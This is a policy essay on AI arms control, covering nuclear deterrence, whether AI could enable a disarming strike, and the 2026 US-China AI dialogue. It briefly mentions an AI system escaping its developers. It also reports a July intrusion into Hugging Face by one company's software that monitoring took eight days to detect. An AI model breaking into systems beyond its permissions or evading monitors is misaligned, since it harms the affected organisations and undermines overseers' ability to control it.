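Chemical weapons have a longer history of restraint, and fear of retaliation in kind explains much of it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first. The main powers in Europe kept large stocks during the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq later used it against Iran. None of the victims could retaliate on anything like the same scale.

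This pattern counts against the claim that limits need no mutual vulnerability. Gas could not destroy a great power, but both sides could suffer from it and neither could prevent retaliation, which was enough to restrain its use. Cyberattacks on infrastructure may be similar, since the victim of a first attack could still retaliate. This precedent suggests that the United States and China could more easily agree not to attack each other's hospitals or power grids than to give up the ability to do so. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an army hit by gas usually knows who fired it, whereas Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the July intrusion into its systems when it announced it.

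The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only one other major non-nuclear agreement since 1945 with international verification requirements, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which has since collapsed. Chemical inspectors can take samples, and Fujimoto and Benz explain that nuclear inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted one that could look the same from outside. No instrument can yet establish what an AI system would do in a war, and researchers who study the inner workings of models do not have methods that other experts would accept as proof.

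The 1995 ban on blinding lasers needed much less checking. It covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but lets armies use lasers to measure distance and guide weapons. Governments gave up little, many people found deliberate blinding repugnant, and few armies had such weapons in service. The ban is also the best precedent for acting early. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026), written by the organisers of a new initiative, recommends this approach for AI.

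Some uses of AI could attract similar stigma. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments could build a taboo against dangerous AI practices as they did against nuclear weapons. A machine that hunts people by their faces or ethnicity could plausibly attract such a taboo. But *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines as a condition for success, and autonomy has few. The same drone may need human approval one day and not the next, which also makes pledges of human control hard to check. The paper also notes that even the chemical and biological weapons bans failed to restrain rogue regimes and terrorists.

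Several writers therefore expect something weaker than treaty limits. Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and prefers "circuit breakers", ways to stop a fast exchange between machines before it spreads. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, which would make research and deployment more open without capping either. McNamara recalls the Cold War idea of graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a small concession and continues if the other matches it. Such steps do not require either government to give up an advantage it values, but they would not stop a third country or a criminal group from downloading an open model that is half a year behind the best.

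## Whether AI could end nuclear retaliation

The four views of AI disagree partly because they assume different things about nuclear weapons. A country that falls behind in AI can still ruin the leading country if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. In that case, no AI lead is fully decisive, and the mutual vulnerability of the Cold War limits what either side can win by competing in AI. If AI let the leading country disarm its rival, that limit would disappear.

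Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment examined this possibility in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. They expect nuclear retaliation to remain possible in most circumstances, and the threat of it to keep restraining even a country far ahead in AI. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times the wealth of North Korea. Yet the United States cannot force Russia or North Korea to concede on what they care about most, such as territory or the survival of the regime.

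This restraint applies only to things a country would risk nuclear war over, so a country that leads in AI could still make smaller gains. Nuclear retaliation also does not protect against loss of control, because an AI system that has escaped its developers has no cities that retaliation could threaten. Whether AI could end nuclear retaliation matters most for the dominance doctrine, which works only if retaliation fails, and for MAIM, because a country that is behind in AI has more reason to resort to sabotage if it expects retaliation to fail.

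### An old argument about sensors and a new one about cost

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology was making nuclear forces harder to hide and protect. States had relied on concealment and on hardening, such as putting missiles in strong silos. Lieber said in a talk with the same title that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing had undercut both. He and Press advised the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think American submarines were vulnerable. That objection does not cover the Russian or Chinese forces that the United States would be trying to find.

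In the newest version of the argument, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) claims that a disarming strike was always physically possible but far too expensive. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. In his example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, so the defending side loses the spending race, but it would win if the interceptor cost $100,000. That would require a hundredfold cut, since a tenfold one would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

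Even a tenfold cut in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence, the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production and launches 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production and launch costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects some of this, because the price of parts includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which is doubtful if its AI is only months behind.

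### Finding submarines

Missile submarines can hide because seawater blocks radar. Navies mostly have to listen for them, which is getting harder as the oceans get noisier and submarines get quieter. Winter-Levy thinks the most plausible use of AI is to combine faint signals from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, underwater drones, and radar satellites used to search for wakes.

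Pimpale gives considerable weight to detecting submarines by their wakes, but Fetter and Sankaran (2024) give good reasons to doubt this method in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. A submarine moving fast near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. When the satellite scans a wide area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, so better software would not make its wake detectable.

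Pimpale also says that satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, but accepts that only underwater drones could follow one for long. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that such drones have little room for batteries, communicate poorly under water and would have to be quiet themselves.

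A country whose submarines are being hunted can respond cheaply by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, suggests in an essay for the Modern War Institute that drones could imitate submarines and draw hunters away. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least another 20 years.

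History is less reassuring for countries whose submarines have to pass through known narrows, where an opponent can concentrate its sensors. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy became fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Chinese submarines also have to pass through narrows, while American submarines sail straight into large oceans. AI could therefore expose China's submarines long before America's, and the vulnerability would no longer be mutual.

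### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and pictures of Chinese launchers are easy to find because the army parades them through Beijing. Software trained on this material could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb.

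The attacker would still need to see the launchers. Satellite cameras work only in daylight and without heavy cloud, conditions that hold over land about 30 per cent of the time on average. Radar works at night and through cloud, but watching a whole country with it is expensive. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 estimate by the US Congressional Budget Office that watching a given area three-quarters of the time would take 88 radar satellites, at about $1 billion each.

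The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but each one covers only about a hundredth as much area per orbit as a larger satellite. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the cost of radar coverage has fallen much less than the price of one satellite suggests. But launch costs have fallen steeply, and Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide nearly constant surveillance.

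An attacker that finds a truck-mounted launcher could still miss it, because a long-range missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and in that time a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 20 to 40 kilometres. Faster image analysis would not shorten the missile's flight. The attacker could bombard everywhere the truck might have gone, which would take up to a dozen nuclear warheads if the truck had to stay on one road, and several dozen if it could use other roads or drive off them. Attacking 100 launchers this way would take 1,200 warheads at a dozen each, or 3,600 at three dozen each, more than twice what New START allowed either side to deploy.

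The alternative is to send the missile new directions in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might block or corrupt the messages.

These figures apply to launchers that have left their bases. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime. In a surprise attack, many of them would be parked together, and the attacker would hardly need AI. A country can fix this by sending its launchers out, but during a crisis its opponent may take that as preparation for war.

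Once dispersed, launchers can hide under nets and bridges, drive at night and mix with decoys. MacDonald finds in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple measures like these can protect launchers today, and that technical measures could do so into the near future. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite picture, an analyst could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads.

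AI may also help countries disguise their nuclear forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (RAND researcher, 2023) that AI could work as a "fog of war machine". For example, software that generates convincing false radio traffic would let a country run hundreds of fake transmitters for every real one. Geist gives good reason to doubt that AI mainly helps the searcher, but nobody has shown which side it will help more.

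### Intercepting the missiles that survive

AI could help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, predict flight paths and design lighter interceptors. But the software would have to learn from examples of enemy decoys, and Winter-Levy observes that rivals can hide their decoys or stage misleading missile tests. Rivals can also avoid the defences. Russia and China are developing hypersonic glide vehicles that fly at 40 to 50 kilometres, too low for the interceptors that protect large areas of the United States, which cannot hit anything below about 100 kilometres. Poseidon, the underwater drone that Putin presented in 2018, would bypass missile defences.

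Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, far more than anyone has built. Golden Dome is also meant to include interceptors in space. A rival would see a system of that size being deployed over several years and could add missiles, decoys or underwater weapons in the meantime. An AI lead could overcome these additions only if it made the interceptors very cheap.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

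An attacker might try to prevent anyone from ordering a nuclear launch instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Command systems include radars, satellites, aircraft, bunkers and communication networks. AI could help locate mobile command posts and, more worryingly, break into networks. It can do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew where it was.

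States defend these networks heavily, using several channels with different software and some equipment that is not digital. An intruder would also have to stay hidden for a long time, and its discovery could start a war. Winter-Levy thinks a successful intrusion would more plausibly delay retaliation than prevent it. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order retaliation, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on the order to launch if its leaders were dead.

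New technology can also protect command systems. Fetter and Sankaran expect thousands of small communication satellites to be much harder to destroy than the few large ones that nuclear forces have relied on. But command networks are the hardest of these cases to judge, because outsiders cannot know what flaws they contain, and AI has improved faster at hacking than at anything needed to find submarines.

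### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five launchers would survive. The chance that none would survive is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

The same attacker would do much better against a small fleet of submarines. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 12, the chance that it destroys them all is about 54 per cent. If only four are at sea and the attacker is certain to destroy the rest in port, the chance rises to about 81 per cent. But a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The chance of destroying all 100 launchers and all 12 submarines is about 0.3 per cent.

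The attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. Getting from 95 to 99.9 per cent is probably much harder than reaching 95, because the last few launchers are likely to be the best hidden.

Independence is a poor assumption, though, because the same satellites and software might guide the whole attack. The software may find nearly every launcher if it works, but miss dozens if a new decoy fools it. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three attacks that each leave about five surviving launchers on average.

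| How the attack works | Chance that no launcher survives | What happens when it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher has a separate 95% chance of destruction | 0.6% | A few survive, rarely more than ten |
| 90% chance that the system destroys 99.9% of launchers, 10% chance that decoys cut this to 51% | 81% | About 49 survive |
| 95% chance that the system destroys every launcher, 5% chance that it destroys none | 95% | All 100 survive |

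Correlated outcomes can make a perfect strike far more likely but a failed one far worse for the attacker. The defender's forces can also fail together, for example if the attacker catches every launcher in garrison, or if all the surviving crews depend on one communication link and it breaks.

Missile defence could stop a few warheads that survived a first strike. Pimpale gives each of the 44 American interceptors a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If five warheads came without decoys, the United States could fire eight or nine interceptors at each, and the chance that any warhead got through would be less than 1 per cent, assuming the misses were independent. If each warhead travelled with ten convincing decoys, about three of the five would get through. If one submarine survived and launched 200 warheads without decoys, about 176 would get through.

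Strategists disagree about how much such numbers should matter. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who held that view might find an imperfect strike tempting in a desperate crisis, though probably not in peacetime.

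The racing model gives a rough idea of how confident a leader would need to be of avoiding retaliation. Its limit for the chance of retaliation is about 29 per cent if retaliation is no worse than losing the race, and about 5 per cent if it is ten times worse. Only the third attack in the table comes near the 5 per cent limit, and the attacker would have to know that it was facing the third case and not the first.

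### Why nobody can rehearse the attack

Engineers normally gain confidence in a system by testing it. To be 95 per cent sure that a system works at least 99.9 per cent of the time, they need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. No government can carry out even one full trial of a disarming strike. Testing malicious software on a rival's nuclear command network might look like the start of a real attack, so the attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, built from whatever its spies had learned.

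An attacker can test some parts of a disarming strike in peacetime by tracking submarines and launchers and comparing the results with other intelligence, as the US Navy did during the Cold War. But Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival may hold back some of its decoys and jammers until war begins. Armies can learn to overcome such countermeasures during a long conventional war, but a disarming strike has to work the first time.

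Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Even a president who believed it would have to launch hundreds of warheads based on its report. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm or subdue it. That precedent is only mildly comforting, because the United States had few bombs at first and no rival AI project to fear.

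Very fast progress would weaken these arguments. Winter-Levy argues that if AI improves the leader's military capabilities faster than rivals can adapt, the rivals will be vulnerable for a time. They would notice new satellites or fields of underwater sensors, but they might not notice if better software suddenly allowed the leader to make sense of data it already had. He expects armed forces to take much longer to test and trust such a breakthrough than to make it. This delay protects rivals only if they use it to scatter their forces, change their decoys or build more weapons.

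### What frightened governments may do

Leaders who fear losing their ability to retaliate may act long before they lose it. Horowitz expects states to be cautious about adding AI to their nuclear forces if they trust those forces, and to take more risks if they doubt them.

The simplest response is to build more weapons. If an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 95 to 99 per cent, the defender needs 500 launchers instead of 100 for five to survive on average. The attacker then needs more warheads to hit them, and its rival sees that growth as a further threat. China's nuclear expansion could partly be such a response, but its motives remain uncertain (Perry World House, 2026).

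A state can also plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles before the incoming warheads land. This makes silo-based missiles much harder to destroy but leaves leaders very little time to think. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that after radar confirms a Russian attack with ordinary ballistic warheads, an American president would have about 14 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles. The president would have only about two minutes if the attack used glide vehicles, which radar detects later.

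Mistakes are more dangerous under such a policy. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. AI might give such officers more time by recognising launches sooner. But developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones. An officer who trusted it too much might also not overrule it when it was wrong. Horowitz thinks the danger of such overtrust is greatest when a technology is new and people overestimate it.

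The third response is to delegate authority to launch, either to commanders in the field or to an automatic system. Retaliation then no longer depends on leaders surviving the first minutes of an attack, but more people or machines can start a nuclear war by mistake. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Its arsenal is small and its leaders have good reason to fear a first strike, so it is a plausible example of a country delegating launch authority out of fear, even without AI.

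These dangers do not depend on whether AI could disarm anyone. Pimpale takes the threat of a disarming strike more seriously than most of the writers here. He also expects governments to expand arsenals and shorten decision times before the large projects he describes are finished. Lalwani and Rehman advise American officials to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon, since Moscow and Beijing may believe them.

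Rehman adds that uncertainty can also discourage attack, because a government that suspects its sensors are being fooled is less likely to strike first. But uncertainty would also make defenders more nervous, which leads to launch on warning. It could therefore prevent a deliberate nuclear war while making an accidental one more likely.

### Whether this fear makes limits easier

Whether states would accept a limit depends on what it covers. A state that trusts its forces gives up little by promising to keep people in control of nuclear launches, as the American and Chinese presidents did in 2024. But a state that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war may want automatic retaliation and refuse to make that promise. Horowitz sees this as a serious obstacle, and it would keep out some of the states whose promises would be most valuable.

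By contrast, fear would make a follower more interested in restricting the tools of a disarming strike, such as radar satellites, interceptors in orbit and undersea sensors. Pimpale argues that the leader would have no reason to accept those limits, because only the lagging side stands to gain. He adds that arms-control treaties have worked only where both sides bore similar burdens. The Washington Naval Treaty, which fixed unequal fleets, is a counterexample for the years it lasted.

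Pimpale also leaves out the leader's own interest in not alarming its opponent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a follower's move to launch on warning raises the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The risk over 20 years would then rise from about 2 per cent to nearly 10, for the leader as well as the follower. A leader that doubted it could ever carry out a disarming strike might reasonably give up some of the tools for one in return for a lower risk of accidental war.

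Inspectors could count satellites and interceptors much as they counted missile launchers, but they could not easily measure improvements in the software that analyses the images. Many of the satellites also have civilian uses, and governments use other satellites to verify arms-control agreements, so a broad ban could remove the means of checking compliance with it. A narrower limit, covering only interceptors in space, would avoid most of these problems but revive the dispute over missile defence that ended the ABM Treaty.

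Restraint around command networks looks more promising, because either side could mistake an intrusion for the start of an attack. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation and holding technical talks on "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Perry World House thinks agreements may be easier to reach on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. However, neither government could verify that the other had stayed out of its networks, and both would probably keep looking for ways in.

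States that are moderately worried about what AI may do in ten years will probably find limits more attractive, because they still have time to negotiate. Limits will probably lose appeal if states fear that their ability to retaliate is already failing, because more warheads and faster launches offer protection sooner than a treaty does. The technical evidence mostly supports the moderate worry, at least for countries with quiet submarines and launchers that can leave their bases in time.

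## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

Limits on AI would be easier to reach if both governments believed that a rival could offset or punish any lead. What they fund, sign and refuse is better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements, which are also meant for voters, companies and the other side's negotiators. The record from 2026 is unusually full because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time.

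### Whether American leaders expect a decisive lead

On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Taken literally, this is the dominance doctrine, but Trump did not explain what the winner would win, and he was arguing with other Americans at the time. Amodei had published his call for a slower pace two days earlier, and Democratic members of Congress were asking the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess so they could pass AI safeguards. CBS News reported that Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and that Johnson said rushed regulation would make the United States lose the race. Both men had reason to use China as an argument against regulation even if they did not expect a decisive lead.

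Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led much of the American side of the AI talks. During the Beijing summit in May, he told CNBC that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A negotiator would probably want to claim this during a summit whether or not it was true. In November he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers. Neither remark implies that the United States could overcome China's nuclear forces.

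American controls on chip exports are better evidence than these remarks, because they cost American companies sales. The Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

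The controls show that Washington considers its lead worth some sacrifice, but they leave a large gap: the United States still licenses sales to China of the H200, from Nvidia's second tier of chips. A government that expected AI to settle its rivalry with China within two or three years would probably not let China buy any advanced AI chips. Bessent has played down the risk, saying that China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chips, and that China is "probably many years behind". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he had also spoken openly of differences between his department and the Commerce Department over the restrictions. The administration may therefore be divided over how much a lead is worth.

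American strategy documents leave a similar impression. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, yet Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, count only two mentions of China in it and say neither deals with Beijing's political aims. Their complaint that the plan does not sound alarmed enough supports Mazarr's finding that American officials do not foresee a sudden, decisive shift.

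### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", and AI is central to it (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). A government can want to lead in science and technology without expecting to dominate every rival. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and now plays a key role in it, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. This is a strong claim about how countries will fight, but it doesn't imply that any of them could escape nuclear retaliation.

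Beijing has also rejected calls to slow AI development. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Chinese leaders see such calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Beijing could have refused because it expects a decisive lead, because it simply wants the economic benefits, or because it distrusts the people asking. It was responding to Amodei's proposal, which would have preserved the democracies' lead, so its refusal is weak evidence about whether it would accept equal terms.

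Xi has nevertheless been more explicit than Trump about a danger to both countries. In June he warned of a "loss of control" over AI, and in July he urged countries to cooperate in keeping it under human control. Trump, speaking at Shenzhen, described the technology as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch, and he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Chinese leaders may be more worried, partly because they also see AI as a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, as Lonergan notes. But the country that is behind also usually gains more from international rules than the one ahead. Soviet leaders likewise became more willing to accept mutual vulnerability when they feared that the Americans might escape it.

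### From nuclear weapons to "super intelligence"

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House readout that Lonergan quotes. The statement covers only the final decision. Either country may still use AI to detect an attack, recommend a response or choose targets, all of which can influence a president with only minutes to decide. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the statement an important point of agreement. She also sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

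After the May 2026 summit, Beijing announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm it. Bessent spoke instead of a protocol to keep criminals and other private groups from exploiting the most powerful models. In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed there that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency".

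Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese readout, as Lonergan quotes it, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and work together against its misuse, and AI "must be kept under human control". The American fact sheet announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't necessarily about machines far more capable than humans. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese readout uses "AI".

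Nobody has explained publicly which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). July's intrusion into Hugging Face illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise the alarm, so the American government could not have warned anyone in the first week, even through a good channel. Officials would also have had to decide whether a break-in by one American company's software at another company's site concerned China.

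On 10 November Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. An exchange of testing methods would be the most substantial of these steps, because each side could learn how the other looks for dangerous abilities. But each would choose what to share, and neither would have to give notice of a training run. Daley expects the side in the lead to refuse to give such notice, because it would help the other side catch up.

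### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Under the broad version, a person would have to take part each time a drone chose a target or a program blocked an attack on a military network. Both armed forces would lose some of the speed they want from AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that China's armed forces hope AI will let them decide and act faster than their opponents. Under the narrow version, a general's order to begin an offensive would satisfy the rule, and the weapons could then select their own targets for as long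 as the offensive lasted.

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding, so no published text from the leaders settles which version they meant. Xinhua's official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but a Chinese official could later deny the promise, or an American official could reduce it to the narrower version, without contradicting any published document.

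The same afternoon, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a more careful document on nuclear weapons. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. All three governments published nearly identical texts, differing mainly in the order of the leaders' names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). None of the four points in Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), mentions AI.

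This sentence comes closer to acknowledging mutual vulnerability than anything else the leaders endorsed that day, but it does not state it. Ronald Reagan used the same words in his 1984 State of the Union address, the year after he announced SDI, and Trump endorsed them while building Golden Dome. A leader can sincerely believe that nobody would win a nuclear war fought today and still try to build a defence that would make one winnable. Washington can therefore endorse the sentence and continue to avoid formally acknowledging that it is vulnerable to China.

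The declaration also commits the three governments to little. It sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals, which China still refuses. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Putin conceded afterwards that its goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply.

Xinhua also reports that Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, "strategic stability" usually refers to nuclear forces, but Xi used the phrase to describe the whole relationship, and his remarks also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan. Governments can mean different things by the phrase, as they did in START I, so its use here is weak evidence that Washington and Beijing share a theory of nuclear stability.

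### What each item costs

| Agreed item | Public record | What a government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | White House readout | The option of letting a machine decide on nuclear use |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | American and Chinese accounts, in different words | Officials' time |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | American fact sheet | Secrecy about an accident, if it decides to report one |
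| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Bessent's speech | Whatever knowledge it chooses to share |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Almost nothing on the narrow version, a lot of speed on the broad one |

The first item would require a country to give something up only if that country came to want automatic retaliation, and neither currently seems to. Only the broad version of the last item would deny both armed forces something they are now trying to obtain, and there is no agreed text for that version.

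Lonergan, who wrote two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, classes the September steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and nobody verifies or enforces them. Her description also fits the November steps. She still thinks both governments worry about AI's part in decisions on nuclear weapons, and China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalation.

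The racing model can show why even a country that hopes to win would accept such measures. In its equal-stakes case, the leader expects +40 from racing and the follower −40. Suppose racing also brings incidents that one side might mistake for an attack, and these lower each side's expected payoff by 10, to +30 and −50. If a communication channel halves that loss, the payoffs become +35 and −45. Both sides are better off with the channel, and the leader still prefers racing to restraint, which is worth 0. Agreement on a channel is therefore almost no evidence about whether either government has given up hope of a decisive lead.

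A communication channel could even make limits less likely. If each side would lose 50 from incidents, the leader would expect −10 from racing and would prefer restraint. A channel that halved this loss would raise the leader's expected payoff to +15, and it would race. The effect is probably small in practice, and few people would want to keep the risk of accidental war high to encourage a treaty.

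Chinese officials also might not answer a call. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, they refused to take American calls on the existing military line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. An exchange between automated cyber systems could be over in minutes, before anyone answered.

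### Two accusations about who would gain

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, believe that China wants AI arms control for two reasons. It plans to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese ones do not. It is also behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a hacking campaign at noon, and nothing an inspector could count would have changed. (They disclose that Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing the verification argument.)

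China's recent behaviour does not fit this account well. A government that was behind and planned to cheat should have welcomed the calls for a slowdown in September, but China rejected them. It also refuses to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons, where it is behind too. A country that is behind seems to favour arms control if the rules mainly hold back the leader, but not if a cap would preserve the gap. The objection about verification is stronger, at least for agreements on how a model may be used. It applies less to counts of chips or large data centres.

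Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people, and to develop AI as fast as possible, rather than pursue a treaty. They admit that the current controls don't block all access. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the West's control of the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. By their own figures, then, denial delays China but doesn't stop it, and it also needs someone to detect cheating.

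The director of a cyberspace institute at Fudan University made the opposite accusation in the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. He was replying to Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary, who told a conference in Shanghai in October that the two countries should put aside their distrust and learn from Cold War arms control. The director accepted that the analogy "deserves serious consideration" but warned that Washington could use the language of arms control to write its existing advantage into international rules. He pointed out that the US government had ordered civilian agencies that same month to remove DeepSeek's software from their systems. The article is not official policy, though a Party newspaper would be unlikely to print an argument that Beijing disliked.

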